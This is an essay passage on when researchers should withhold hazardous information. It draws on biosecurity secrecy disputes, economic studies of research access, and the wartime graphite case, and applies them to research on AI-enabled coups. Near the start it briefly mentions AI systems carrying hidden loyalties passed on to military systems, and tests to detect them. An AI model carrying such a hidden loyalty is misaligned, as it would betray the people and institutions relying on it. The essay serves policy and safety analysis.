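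**They describe it in general terms to everyone.** All four views could permit this. Sidgwick would object only if the general idea was too dangerous to spread. Thompson would also expect the advocates to say that they have left out details, and why, so that legislators can question the omission.

80,000 Hours has already published an account at roughly this level of detail, explaining that AI systems with hidden loyalties could pass them on to later systems, which the military might then use. Legislators can see from this why they might want independent tests, without learning how anyone would build such a system. But they can't easily tell from it how likely a coup is, and they may need to know that before they approve an expensive law.

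### Advocates who could not give their reasons

Biosecurity advocates have faced a similar problem. Montazeri considers stockpiling powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion, not counting storage. Because they last only about five years, replacing them would cost about $8 billion a year. To defend such spending, advocates need to explain why a future pathogen could be so much worse than familiar ones and why ordinary masks would not be enough, and that explanation may itself be hazardous.

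One of Montazeri's mentors said that biosecurity advocates in effective altruism could not fully disclose their reasons for particular policies. People outside the movement therefore could not scrutinise the proposals or help improve them. The mentor said this made others suspicious and was "already leading to a backlash". Another contributor described a sympathetic professor who could not understand how these advocates expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss.

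This testimony comes from unnamed people and doesn't identify any policy that failed. A later reader had found only disputes about DNA screening and the effects of language models online, and asked what the backlash had consisted of. A commenter who works in biosecurity offered several links but classed them as suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash against the movement. The reader looked at one, a 2019 article by Filippa Lentzos, and thought the disagreement was mainly about how much weight to give unlikely but catastrophic events. Advocates could have faced that objection even if they had disclosed every detail.

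The post is therefore reasonable evidence that some advocates met suspicion, but weak evidence that secrecy caused a wider backlash.

### Safer arguments for the same policy

Another commenter on Montazeri's post advised advocates to use the least hazardous argument that supports a policy. The danger of natural pandemics is enough to justify most pandemic response plans, and the danger of laboratory accidents justifies many preventive measures. Only a few policies require discussing engineered weapons. Asked about protective equipment, the commenter thought natural outbreaks could justify stockpiling basic equipment and accidents could justify developing better respirators. The commenter later conceded that defence officials might respond more to deliberate threats, since countering them is part of their job.

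Advocates of safeguards against coups can often do the same. Tests for hidden loyalties would also help detect sabotage by a foreign intelligence service, so a legislator who cares only about sabotage has a good reason to vote for them. Advocates who share that concern can honestly say so, even if they worry more about coups. People often support a law for several reasons and don't have to state them all.

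The argument becomes misleading when the public reason would not justify what the advocates are asking for. For example, natural pandemics might justify a modest stockpile of masks but not $40 billion of respirators. The argument is also misleading if the advocates don't believe the public reason, or if they deny having another one when a legislator asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection to Rawls, that people who must argue only from shared reasons may offer arguments they find unpersuasive themselves.

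A substitute reason can also produce the wrong law. Legislators worried about foreign sabotage might let a company's chief executive appoint the testers, because the chief executive also wants to catch spies. Their law would follow from the argument they were given, but it would not protect against a hidden loyalty ordered by the chief executive, which is what the advocates most wanted to prevent.

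Advocates can avoid most of this by saying that they have a further reason and are withholding some of its details. This makes the secret shallow, so a legislator can ask for a private briefing, support the law on the public grounds alone, or vote against it.

### Asking companies for more openness

Some advocates demand transparency from AI companies and governments while keeping their own analysis private. This can be consistent, because companies and governments have powers that the advocates lack. A company that controls advanced AI systems may be able to use them against the public, and a government can also tax and imprison people. Citizens need to know who can give instructions to a military AI system more than they need to read every essay about how someone might misuse it.

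The demands can also be for different kinds of information. A researcher can ask a company to reveal who controls its systems without asking it to publish those systems' security flaws. Davidson and colleagues, for example, don't ask companies to publish everything.

A researcher has to hold herself to the standard she applies to companies when the circumstances are similar. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, who defend secrecy, accept that anyone who acts in secret should be willing to let others do so in relevantly similar circumstances. If a researcher may withhold details because they would help a plotter, so may a company. If she refuses to accept "it's too dangerous to discuss" from a company without outside scrutiny, she should not expect a legislature to accept it from her.

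The difference in power also shrinks as her influence grows. A private essay that nobody acts on gives her almost no power over others. But once legislators rely on it to write a law, the people who must obey that law can reasonably ask her some of the questions she asks companies, such as who checked the analysis and who paid for it.

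## How secrecy keeps newcomers and critics away

A secrecy norm can keep newcomers and sceptics out of a research field. Newcomers can't learn what insiders already know, and they avoid permitted work because nobody has told them clearly what is off limits. Sceptics can't examine the case that insiders ask them to accept.

These problems need different remedies. Inviting a promising student to a private reading group teaches her what insiders know, but doesn't help a sceptic whom nobody would invite. A clear rule about what people may publish would reassure the student about her own paper, but it wouldn't give her or the sceptic access to anyone else's.

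### Learning what insiders know

A newcomer normally starts with the published literature. If much of the work is private, she may spend months on a question that someone has already answered in an unpublished memo. She may also conclude that nobody has thought of an obvious objection, even though insiders settled it years ago.

In *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, Montazeri described how secrecy felt in 2023 to people entering biosecurity through effective altruism. Senior people disagreed about what was hazardous, and explaining their views with real examples was risky. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder she called the gatekeeper, had so little time that newcomers couldn't learn their reasoning in one-to-one conversations, let alone criticise it.

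In her account, junior people therefore deferred to senior ones without fully understanding the senior people's reasons. A biosecurity researcher who read her draft said that some juniors fixated on a "gospel" of a few approved projects. People kept asking the researcher whether to expect work on protective equipment or on germ-killing ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options. The researcher knew of many other defensive ideas and sensed that even some experienced colleagues were reluctant to explore them. In the comments, someone working on protective equipment admitted they had started "by deference".

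Other commenters qualified this account. The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving thought people could openly discuss plenty of safer subjects, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons. Tessa Alexanian and Chris Bakerlee, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had already written guidance for reading groups and newcomers. Montazeri had said the guidance did not reflect a consensus among senior people. A commenter found this surprising, because the people who wrote the guidance or were thanked in it seemed to include a large share of them.

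Alexanian replied that she hardly counted as senior, since many of her colleagues had worked full-time on biological risks for a decade or more. Another commenter suggested that newcomers think of her as senior because she posts on the forum and gives talks. If that is right, some newcomers defer to the most visible people in the field instead of the most experienced.

### Permitted work that nobody writes

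A chilling effect occurs when people avoid permitted work because they fear crossing an unclear line. Suppose, as an illustration, that a paper is worth 10 to its author and that crossing the line would cost her 50 in lost funding and goodwill. If she knows that the paper is acceptable, she writes it. If she sees a 25% chance that it isn't, the expected penalty is

0.25 × 50 = 12.5

This is more than the paper is worth to her, so she drops it. With these values, she will write a paper only if she thinks the chance of crossing the line is below 20%.

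Suppose 100 authors are in this position and their 25% estimate is accurate. Seventy-five of the papers would be acceptable, but nobody writes any of them. If the authors knew in advance where the line was, they would write all 75. Even a stricter rule that clearly ruled out 40 of the papers would leave 60, so a vague norm can suppress more research than a strict one.

Newcomers suffer most when the line is unclear. An established researcher who knows her colleagues' views might put her chance of crossing it at 5%, which makes the expected penalty only 2.5. She may also have less to lose because her job is secure. She may therefore publish a harmless paper that a student would withhold.

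The student could ask someone. A reliable answer would be worth up to 7.5 to her, because she would have a 75% chance of learning that she can safely write a paper worth 10. But she would have to find someone with the time and authority to answer, and she might worry that describing the idea would make her look careless.

The guidance by Alexanian and Bakerlee left much unclear about what was safe to share. According to Montazeri, it didn't cover what people could put in blog posts, tweets or shared documents, or what they could safely discuss with a language model. She had worried that her own post might be hazardous. Alexanian expected criticism of the guidance from several directions, so a newcomer who followed it carefully could still annoy someone. Some people wanted more explicit rules. More cautious people might think that urging caution draws attention to the existence of dangerous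 information, and less cautious people might think that the guidance encouraged too much secrecy and deference.

One commenter avoided working on technologies that might have done more good but seemed hazardous, partly because they were unsure how to share information selectively. The commenter also disliked having to be secretive, and some of the work may have been too dangerous to discuss, so this was only partly a chilling effect. According to the same thread, secrecy also hurts careers, because junior researchers who can't publish their work can't use it to prove their competence.

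Research on AI-enabled power concentration has no agreed list of forbidden topics, and its penalties are informal. Davidson and colleagues recommend working through coup scenarios, while Hadshar prefers work that is harder to misuse, so a student who wants to write a detailed threat model can't tell from these views whether her paper would be welcome.

### Arguing without the threat models

Another commenter, who ran an effective altruism group, said members often decided biological threats were not very important or could not threaten humanity's survival. Some were biologists and engineers who would have suited the field. Neither they nor the organiser had seen the threat models that worried specialists.

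The organiser gave the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who writes a blog series called "Exaggerating the risks". In July 2023 he published a post giving reasons to doubt claims about biological risk. The organiser found the post disappointing, but could not tell whether the private threat models would dispel Thorstad's doubts or confirm them.

Outsiders can't tell from public forecasts alone whether specialists are right about a danger. A commenter cited a tournament in which forecasters with strong track records put the risk of human extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at about 14% of the risk from nuclear war, while specialists put it at 1.8 times the nuclear risk. The specialists might have known something the forecasters didn't, or they might have overrated the danger they studied. An outsider would need to see the specialists' reasons to tell which.

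The organiser suggested a public document that would point to credible threat models without revealing anything dangerous. One respondent doubted this was possible, because a threat model detailed enough to convince a demanding sceptic would probably be too hazardous to publish. Another thought it could work and proposed adding that the omitted threats might be even worse.

That addition would make the argument very hard to criticise. If Thorstad showed that every published threat was implausible, insiders could reply that the unpublished ones were more serious. He couldn't show that the insiders were wrong, and they would never find out whether their best argument could survive his objections.

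Secrecy explains only part of the disagreement. One commenter pointed out that outside effective altruism, few people think a catastrophe is unimportant merely because it would leave some survivors. Lack of access also didn't stop Thorstad from publishing his series, which ran until at least 2024, but it did make him depend on what insiders chose to say. The series quoted Montazeri's claim that secrecy was causing a backlash, and a reader who followed the quotation back to Montazeri's post found no examples there.

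These accounts of biosecurity come mostly from people who cared enough about the problem to comment on it, so they would miss anyone who had quietly given up on the field. They can't show how common the experience was. Most describe the situation in 2023, and the funders, their staff and the guidance may have changed since.

### When scientists gained access to mice

The economics paper *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) measured what happened to a field when access to genetically engineered laboratory mice became easier. DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for making these mice, Cre-lox and Onco. It required academics to buy a licence, report their progress every year and promise it a share of the revenue from any commercial product. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that let academics use the mice for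 free under a simple licence. Mice made by a third technique, knock-out, had always been easy to obtain.

The economists collected 2,171 papers, each describing a new mouse, and tracked their citations through 2006. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. The economists compared the change in citations to those 130 papers with the change for the rest, adjusting for each paper's age. The timing of the agreements seems to have surprised researchers, so the difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of easier access.

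Annual citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase came mainly from people, institutions and topics that had no previous connection with the mouse in question:

| Measure | New to that mouse | Already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by senior author | +38% | +13% (could be chance) |
| Citing institutions | +27% | +13% (weak evidence) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |
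| Keywords | +26% | −7% (could be chance) |

A "new" author here is someone who had not previously been the senior author of a paper citing the paper on that mouse. Many of them were probably experienced scientists from neighbouring subjects, so the study is better evidence about people moving between fields than about students starting their careers.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Slides by Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, include a test that lets citations to the affected papers follow their own trend. In that test, the initial jump in citations by new authors shrinks to 12% and could be due to chance, but those citations grow about 5% a year faster after the agreements. This suggests that newcomers arrived gradually, which makes sense if they had to plan experiments first. In the version Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) published in an economics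 journal, easier access again brought in new researchers and more varied research, and it did not reduce the creation of new mice.

Murray and colleagues explain the arrival of outsiders with a simple model. Let α be the chance that the scientist already working on a project wants to take the obvious next step. If she doesn't, let φ be the chance that a scientist from another project hears about it and takes that step instead. The chance that somebody does it is

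α + (1 − α)φ

Suppose, for illustration, that a project's current members have a 60% chance of taking the next step, and that outsiders who know about the project have a 25% chance of taking it if the members don't. Openness then raises the overall chance from 60% to 70%. When outsiders can't learn about the project, the next step depends entirely on its members. In research on power concentration, the outsider might be a constitutional lawyer who would happily spend a month on a legal question that bores an AI researcher.

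The Onco mice also provide some evidence about how fear of crossing a line affects research. Scientists could already get these mice from a non-profit laboratory before 1999, but using them without a licence risked a lawsuit from DuPont. The agreement removed most of that risk while changing access much less, and citations to the Onco papers rose by 27%. Citations to the Cre-lox papers rose by 47%, but those mice had also been much harder to obtain. The parallel with the chilling effect is imperfect because DuPont did prohibit the unlicensed use that scientists were avoiding.

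### When pathogen rules became stricter

Research on dangerous pathogens provides a test of the opposite change, because the US government tightened access after somebody mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the new laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 banned certain people, including fugitives, users of illegal drugs and some foreign nationals, from possessing listed pathogens. A 2002 law required laboratories to register and the government to vet everyone who would have access.

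*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for signs of damage from these laws in published papers on anthrax and Ebola. It found more growth than damage, with the number of papers, the number of authors and the arrival of new authors all pointing to an expanding field after 2002. The researchers had expected work to become concentrated around a few gatekeeper institutions, but it didn't.

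Dias and colleagues did find some costs. Authors came and went more quickly than in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium used for comparison. The number of papers per million dollars of US funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. It also fell for *Klebsiella*, from 26 to 17, so the new laws can't explain the whole drop. Dias and colleagues also warn that these figures are rough. If the field published more papers but far fewer per dollar, its funding must have risen steeply. The money may have attracted more newcomers than the rules kept out, and the study can't show how many would have come with the same money and no new rules.

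Collaboration between US and foreign scientists shrank in the part of anthrax research that did not require possessing live, virulent bacteria, although the restrictions should have affected that work least. This looks like a chilling effect. Scientists may have avoided permitted collaborations because they were unsure of the rules, though the study doesn't establish the reason.

### Why ideas are different

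DuPont's licences and the pathogen laws restricted materials, so a scientist who couldn't get a mouse could still read the paper about it, criticise the results and perhaps use a similar mouse. When a threat model is kept private, outsiders have no text to criticise. More funding can pay for a secure laboratory, but it won't help critics find mistakes in a memo they can't read.

Controls on materials can also make it much clearer what is allowed. The US government publishes its list of restricted pathogens, and laboratories can apply to work with them. According to Morse, the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members for comments while officials were drafting an earlier version of the rules in 1996. A norm against spreading dangerous ideas usually has no list, application form or public consultation, so it probably creates more of the uncertainty that produces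 a chilling effect.

In another respect, research on power concentration is easier to enter than mouse research, because it requires no patented mice or secure laboratories. Anyone with access to a library can start writing about coups, and may rediscover a withheld idea without knowing that someone already had it. The mouse study makes it plausible that private threat models keep out new people and new topics, but its percentages don't apply to a field that relies mostly on arguments.

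### Getting into research on power concentration

80,000 Hours roughly estimates that a few dozen people work on the problem, many of them part-time. The funding information in Hadshar's guide is from September 2025, so the field may have grown since. In a field this small, even five new critics would noticeably change the range of opinion.

People who want to join the field can fill in a form run by Forethought, which shares responses with other researchers and can sometimes help with funding or mentorship. It doesn't promise everyone a reply. The guide also mentions a recent Future of Life Foundation fellowship on using AI to improve human reasoning, a related but much broader topic than power concentration. Since 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round, a newcomer without personal contacts has few places to apply, and each rejection matters more than it would in a large field.

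A newcomer can still learn a good deal without anyone's permission. Hadshar's guide links to research papers and lists of possible projects, and names four areas where some people could start now, including training AI systems to obey the law and checking them for signs of tampering. Newcomers also don't have to join an established organisation for their work to be taken seriously. The guide recommends papers on "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI systems take over their roles, and on the "intelligence curse", in which governments neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. These papers came from people who worked outside the organisations that the guide lists as active in the field.

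Sceptics can also criticise the main case for concern without seeing anything private, which puts them in a better position than sceptics in biosecurity were. Hadshar sets out five arguments against working on the problem, including that power may stay widely distributed anyway and that concentrating it might reduce other dangers from AI. She also cites published studies of past coups, which a historian could check. Sceptics would lose this advantage if insiders replied that their best evidence is secret.

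### Screening for judgment

There is a reasonable case for discouraging some people from entering the field. Careless work could give someone ideas for seizing power, but it could also backfire by promoting the wrong policies. Hadshar gives the example of stricter government oversight of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials. A newcomer who had thought only about companies could campaign for a law that increased the overall danger. Experienced researchers also have limited time to teach people, and each additional person who can publish independently raises the chance that somebody releases something harmful.

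Enthusiastic public warnings may themselves be dangerous. A commenter on Montazeri's post had heard that many countries started biological weapons programmes because they learned that other countries thought such weapons were powerful. If so, many people announcing that AI could make seizing power easy might encourage those who want to seize it. However, the commenter gave no source for this claim, and campaigns to prevent coups need some public attention to succeed.

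80,000 Hours advises people to choose another problem if they doubt their judgment or have nobody with good judgment to consult. Asking people who doubt their judgment to stay away improves the field only if people with poor judgment are more likely to doubt it. Suppose 100 people are considering entering, half of them with good judgment. If 40% of those with good judgment doubt themselves and stay away, but only 20% of the others do, then 30 people with good judgment and 40 with poor judgment enter. The share with good judgment falls from 50% to 43%. It would rise to 57% if the two rates were reversed. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

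Asking people to consult someone with good judgment may help, since a sensible adviser can spot overconfidence. But a newcomer who already knows researchers in the field will find an adviser more easily than an equally careful one who doesn't.

Insiders who screen applicants can easily mistake disagreement for poor judgment. Suppose an applicant argues that insiders exaggerate the danger of publishing threat models. They may consider this view reckless, and they may be right. But if they do exaggerate the danger, they will reject the applicant for pointing out their mistake. The applicant can't easily prove them wrong, because nobody can test most claims in the field.

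Insiders could reduce this problem by judging applicants on how they behave instead of what they conclude. Someone who thinks the field is far too secretive can still keep a confidential draft private, ask for advice before publishing and admit mistakes, and agreeing with every senior researcher doesn't guarantee that an applicant will do any of these things.

Researchers in the field tolerate some disagreement. Hadshar reports that the experts she and her colleagues consulted disagree about which route to concentrated power matters most. But Forethought's form is for people who want to help reduce the risk, so someone who thinks the whole risk is overblown has little reason to fill it in.

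## When withholding is worth its costs

Careful advocates of secrecy accept that it lets mistakes go uncorrected, gives gatekeepers power, breeds suspicion and keeps critics away. They think some research is dangerous enough to withhold anyway. Whether they are right about a particular paper depends mostly on what people plotting to seize power, and people trying to stop them, would each do with it.

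### Security services and universities

Academics normally publish their findings unless they have a reason not to, while security services share theirs only with people who need them. A commenter on an online review of an essay about secrecy wrote that security-service norms "tend closer to the mark" than academic ones. The commenter is very probably Gregory Lewis, since others in the discussion call him Greg and he mentions bioterrorism as his field. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish recommend Lewis's article on information hazards in biotechnology in their guide to sharing risky information.

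Greg wants researchers to disclose information in whatever way gives well-meaning people the largest advantage over malicious ones. Often this means telling everyone, such as when malicious people already know the information or can't use it, or when no private channel reaches the defenders. In other cases he would tell the defenders first. He points out that government experts who look for weaknesses may be much better at it than terrorists, so they would be unwise to blog about their exercises. Specialists in power concentration could likewise spot an opportunity that an ambitious general would have missed.

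Another argument for withholding is that nobody can undo publication. Suppose, as an illustration, that a paper has an 80% chance of doing 6 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 15 units of harm. Publishing it now has an expected value of

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 15 = 1.8

If the author spends a year finding out whether her paper is beneficial or harmful, she can then withhold it if it is harmful. Even if the delay reduces the benefit from 6 to 5, the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 5 = 4. But if she learns nothing during the year, she faces the same risk of harm for a smaller benefit. The expected value of publishing is then only 1, and she should have published at once. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to delay only when the author can use the delay to learn something.

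The harm may also be extreme. A paper that made entrenchment even slightly more likely could do more damage than many useful papers could offset. However, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that higher stakes amplify the effects of disclosure in both directions. If a paper gives plotters an idea that raises the chance of a coup by 1 in 1,000, but prompts safeguards that lower it by 2 in 1,000, publishing is better however terrible a coup would be.

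Defenders of secrecy can also doubt that the public would contribute much. In *Some thoughts on public discourse*, a funder who had published detailed reasoning for nearly a decade could recall almost no public comments from unexpected sources that raised important new points. The critique of the *AI 2027* forecast shows that such comments do occur, but an author who thinks one is unlikely may reasonably decide that the chance of getting one doesn't justify a large risk.

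Telling defenders first works best when there are few of them and they are easy to identify. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite computer security as a field where a delay can allow time to build defences. They also warn that less openness could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations.

With some threats, the defenders include almost everyone. *A Different View of Homeland Security Information* (Federation of American Scientists, 2008) reports Stephen Flynn's argument that civilians and local officials are far more likely than soldiers or federal agents to respond first to terrorism. On 11 September 2001, passengers did not need security clearances to stop the only hijacked aircraft that failed to reach its target.

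Stopping a coup may also depend on ordinary people, such as soldiers who refuse an order or engineers who notice that someone has tampered with an AI system. Greg's general principle still applies to research on power concentration, but a security service's usual list of trusted recipients does not, because it would include the military and the head of state's office.

### Kantrowitz on secrecy over time

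Greg was replying to Will Bradshaw's review of *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay by the engineering professor Arthur Kantrowitz (1989). Kantrowitz argued that a democracy in a long peacetime rivalry gains more from openness than its enemies do, even though they can read what it publishes. He was writing about military technology, and he accepted secrecy about things like submarine positions.

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. Scientists can attack a cherished error at open meetings and in journals. Inside a secret project, the same dispute becomes political, and the side with more influence tends to win even if its technical case is worse.

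Kantrowitz also thought secrecy leads to corruption. Officials can use it to hide waste or get ahead of a rival agency, and colleagues who see them get away with it learn to do the same. This takes time to spread, so secrecy can work well for a while in a new organisation whose members bring better habits. His example was the American scientific organisations of the Second World War, and he was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and corrupt secrecy system.

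Bradshaw found this plausible but noted that Kantrowitz gave few concrete examples and cited even fewer sources. He was especially wary because the conclusion suited his own preference for openness. He also pointed out that companies often develop products in secret and don't seem to fail in the way Kantrowitz expected secret government projects to fail.

Greg agreed that secrecy has costs but saw little evidence that they keep growing. Defence contractors and agencies such as the NSA had worked in secret for decades, and he had no impression that they were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He admitted that larger budgets could have hidden a decline, but he thought anyone who claimed there was one should have to show it.

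He also cited successes, including the Manhattan Project. Bradshaw replied that Kantrowitz would expect a short wartime project to do well, so a better counterexample would be a major success by an institution that had been secret for decades. Greg's NSA example comes closer. The agency was already more than twenty years old when IBM designed DES, and it probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, which DES was designed to resist, years before outside researchers published it. One success doesn't show that the agency avoided decline, but it counts against the idea that long secrecy always ruins technical work.

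Bradshaw and Greg agreed that the main uncertainty was whether the harm from secrecy stays fairly constant or grows over time. If it stays constant, withholding can remain worthwhile indefinitely, but if it grows, even a well-justified secrecy norm will eventually do more harm than good. Research on power concentration is too new to provide evidence either way. Current researchers may handle secrets responsibly because they learned their habits in open research, but people who join later may learn theirs in a more secretive field.

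Kantrowitz proposed running small, unclassified research programmes alongside the secret ones, with no access to their secrets. Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected to open research on cryptography because a few mathematicians might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz took this objection to imply that open researchers could find things that foreign governments would miss even with their best secret efforts, and he asked whether open researchers might also find things that American agencies had missed.

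A similar arrangement could help here. Some researchers could publish general work on coups without seeing anyone's private threat models. If they kept rediscovering the withheld ideas, the people withholding those ideas would learn that their secrecy offered little protection.

### Who gains more from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare how much publishing a finding helps people who would misuse it with how much it helps people defending against them. The first question is whether the attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. The next is whether they could use it, since they might never read the paper, or might lack the money, staff or other knowledge needed to carry out the idea.

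Publishing research most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability a "Goldilocks zone".

Defenders, too, may already know about the danger or be unable to understand the paper, in which case publication helps them less. It helps them more if it leads many new people to look for a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if people can adopt it cheaply.

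Fields differ greatly in how well defenders can use published information. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would have helped countries build nuclear weapons without helping anyone defend against them.

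Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That means setting aside the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publication does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Otherwise every research group could use the others as an excuse.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse and the defences against it, so it leaves out other benefits of openness, including scientific progress and greater civilian involvement in science. An author who uses it still has to consider separately whether withholding work would lose outsiders' trust or keep newcomers away.

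A published threat model of power concentration may be of little use to a head of state with loyal lawyers and an intelligence service, because their staff could write a better one. It may also be of little use to a lone extremist, who has no army or AI company to use. The people it would help most are probably those with some of the necessary power but only part of the necessary knowledge. For example, an executive might control advanced AI systems but know little about emergency law, while a senior official might know the law but not what the systems can do.

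Many legislators and employees know less than either of them, so publication could teach defenders a great deal. But defenders also need to be able to act on what they learn.

### Repairing institutions

Shevlane and Dafoe expect many kinds of AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because such misuse exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People can't easily stop recognising one another by voice, and wouldn't want to.

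The same reasoning, extended to constitutions, suggests that weaknesses in institutions can be very slow to repair. A legislature may need years to close a loophole in its emergency laws, and the president who has to sign the new law may benefit from the old one.

Suppose that such a loophole will matter for twenty years. While only its discoverers know about it, there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody else finds it and uses it to seize power. Publication raises this to 3% a year until the legislature closes the loophole, after which the chance is zero. Telling only a few trusted legislators raises it to 1%. If the yearly chance is r and the loophole stays open for t years, the total chance that someone uses it is 1 − (1 − r)^t, by the same arithmetic as for readers finding an error. All of these figures are invented:

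| Who is told | Yearly chance | Time until repair | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5% | Never repaired | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 3% | 1 month | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 3% | 5 years | 14% |
| Trusted legislators | 1% | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Trusted legislators | 1% | 10 years | 9.6% |

Publishing is clearly best if the repair takes a month, as it might for software. If the repair takes more than about 3.3 years, as many legal reforms do, publishing is no safer than telling nobody.

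Telling only the trusted legislators is better still if they can close the loophole within five years. If they need ten because they can't publicly explain why the law has to change, telling them is no better than telling nobody. The Cato Institute's *Secrecy Unsafe* quotes Jacob Shapiro's related argument that officials who restrict information cut themselves off from scientists and engineers, who are often better at finding weaknesses and solutions.

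The result also depends on what plotters already know. If they have found the loophole themselves, and the chance that someone uses it is 3% a year even without publication, the chance over twenty years of secrecy is 46%. Publishing is then much safer, even if the repair takes five years.

### The graphite measurements

The withheld measurements of graphite are a well-known case in which secrecy may have helped. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 graphite was much more convenient than heavy water, which was very scarce.

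Leo Szilard had already failed to keep one set of fission results secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how in 1939 Szilard and his friends asked physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to share their papers privately and delay printing them. Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. Its members doubted that everyone would comply and feared losing credit and funding. An inaccurate press report had also led them to believe that the main result was already public. They published in April, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments to the possibilities of nuclear energy.

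Szilard tried again the next year, after Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper at the idea of withholding the figure, but he did so when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen concluded from their own experiment that graphite would not work, and Germany concentrated on heavy water instead. According to Weart, publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

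*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this story. A modern simulation puts pure carbon's tendency to absorb neutrons at about 3.15 millibarns. Fermi's withheld figure of 3.0 was much closer to this than Bothe's 7.5, but its accuracy was almost certainly luck, because both men used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

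The larger problem was the German graphite. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with about 1.4 for the purest graphite the Americans produced. The Americans made theirs from an unusually pure petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and badly needed its coke for steel. By February 1942 the German army knew that Bothe's sample contained boron, but it thought making purer carbon was practically impossible. Park and colleagues therefore see the choice of heavy water as a reasonable response to shortages.

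If they are right, publishing Fermi's figure would probably have changed little. It might still have helped the Germans, because the physicist Werner Heisenberg had predicted almost the same value, and a match could have led them to suspect impurities sooner. They would then have had to find better coke during a war. Greg's claim that early nuclear secrecy gave the Manhattan Project a decisive lead is therefore doubtful, at least for graphite.

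German secrecy may also have made it harder to correct Bothe's mistake. The army circulated research reports only to people it thought needed them. Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the graphite a few months after Bothe's experiment, but Bothe apparently never learned of this directly.

The American physicists could withhold the figure without doing much harm because the people who needed it to build a reactor already had it. A threat model for a coup is different because many of the people who need it are outside the group that wrote it.

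### Deciding part by part

Authors often ask whether to publish a report when they could ask the question about each part of it. Suppose a report first explains a general danger and recommends a safeguard, then lists warning signs, and finally describes in detail how a plotter could defeat the existing checks. These values are illustrative:

| Part | Public benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
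| Danger and safeguard | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Warning signs | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Detailed method | 1 | 6 | −5 |

Publishing everything has a net value of 12 − 7.5 = 4.5, and publishing nothing has a value of 0. Withholding only the detailed method has a net value of 11 − 1.5 = 9.5, more than twice the value of full publication.

Splitting the report can also reduce the effect of a gatekeeper's bias. A gatekeeper who counts all of the harm but only a fifth of the benefit would weigh a harm of 7.5 against a benefit of 2.4 and block the whole report. Judging each part separately, the same gatekeeper would publish the first part, with a benefit of 1.6 and a harm of 1, and the second, with a benefit of 0.6 and a harm of 0.5. Only the detailed method would stay private, as it would under an unbiased judge.

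This assumes that readers can use each part without the others. Suppose reviewers need the detailed method to check whether the recommended safeguard would stop it. Without that part they can't tell if the recommendation is sound, and its benefit falls from 8 to some smaller number b. Withholding the method is then worth

b + 3 − 1.5 = b + 1.5

Withholding is worth less than the 4.5 from full publication whenever b is below 3. If b is 2, for example, withholding is worth 3.5, and the author should publish everything unless she has a better option.

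One option is to show the detailed method to a few independent reviewers and publish their verdict. Suppose this brings the benefit of the first part back up to 7, with a 5% chance that the method leaks and does its full 6 units of harm. The net value is

7 + 3 − 1.5 − 0.05 × 6 = 8.2

Sharing the method with only a few reviewers is better than publishing everything or withholding the method from everyone. But a few reviewers can miss an error that a wider readership would catch, and their review would recover less of the benefit of publishing if outsiders didn't trust them.

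A plotter may also work out the missing part from the rest. If there is a 50% chance of this, publishing the first two parts adds 3 units of expected harm, which reduces the original 9.5 to 6.5. Withholding the method is still better than publishing everything, until the chance reaches about 83%.

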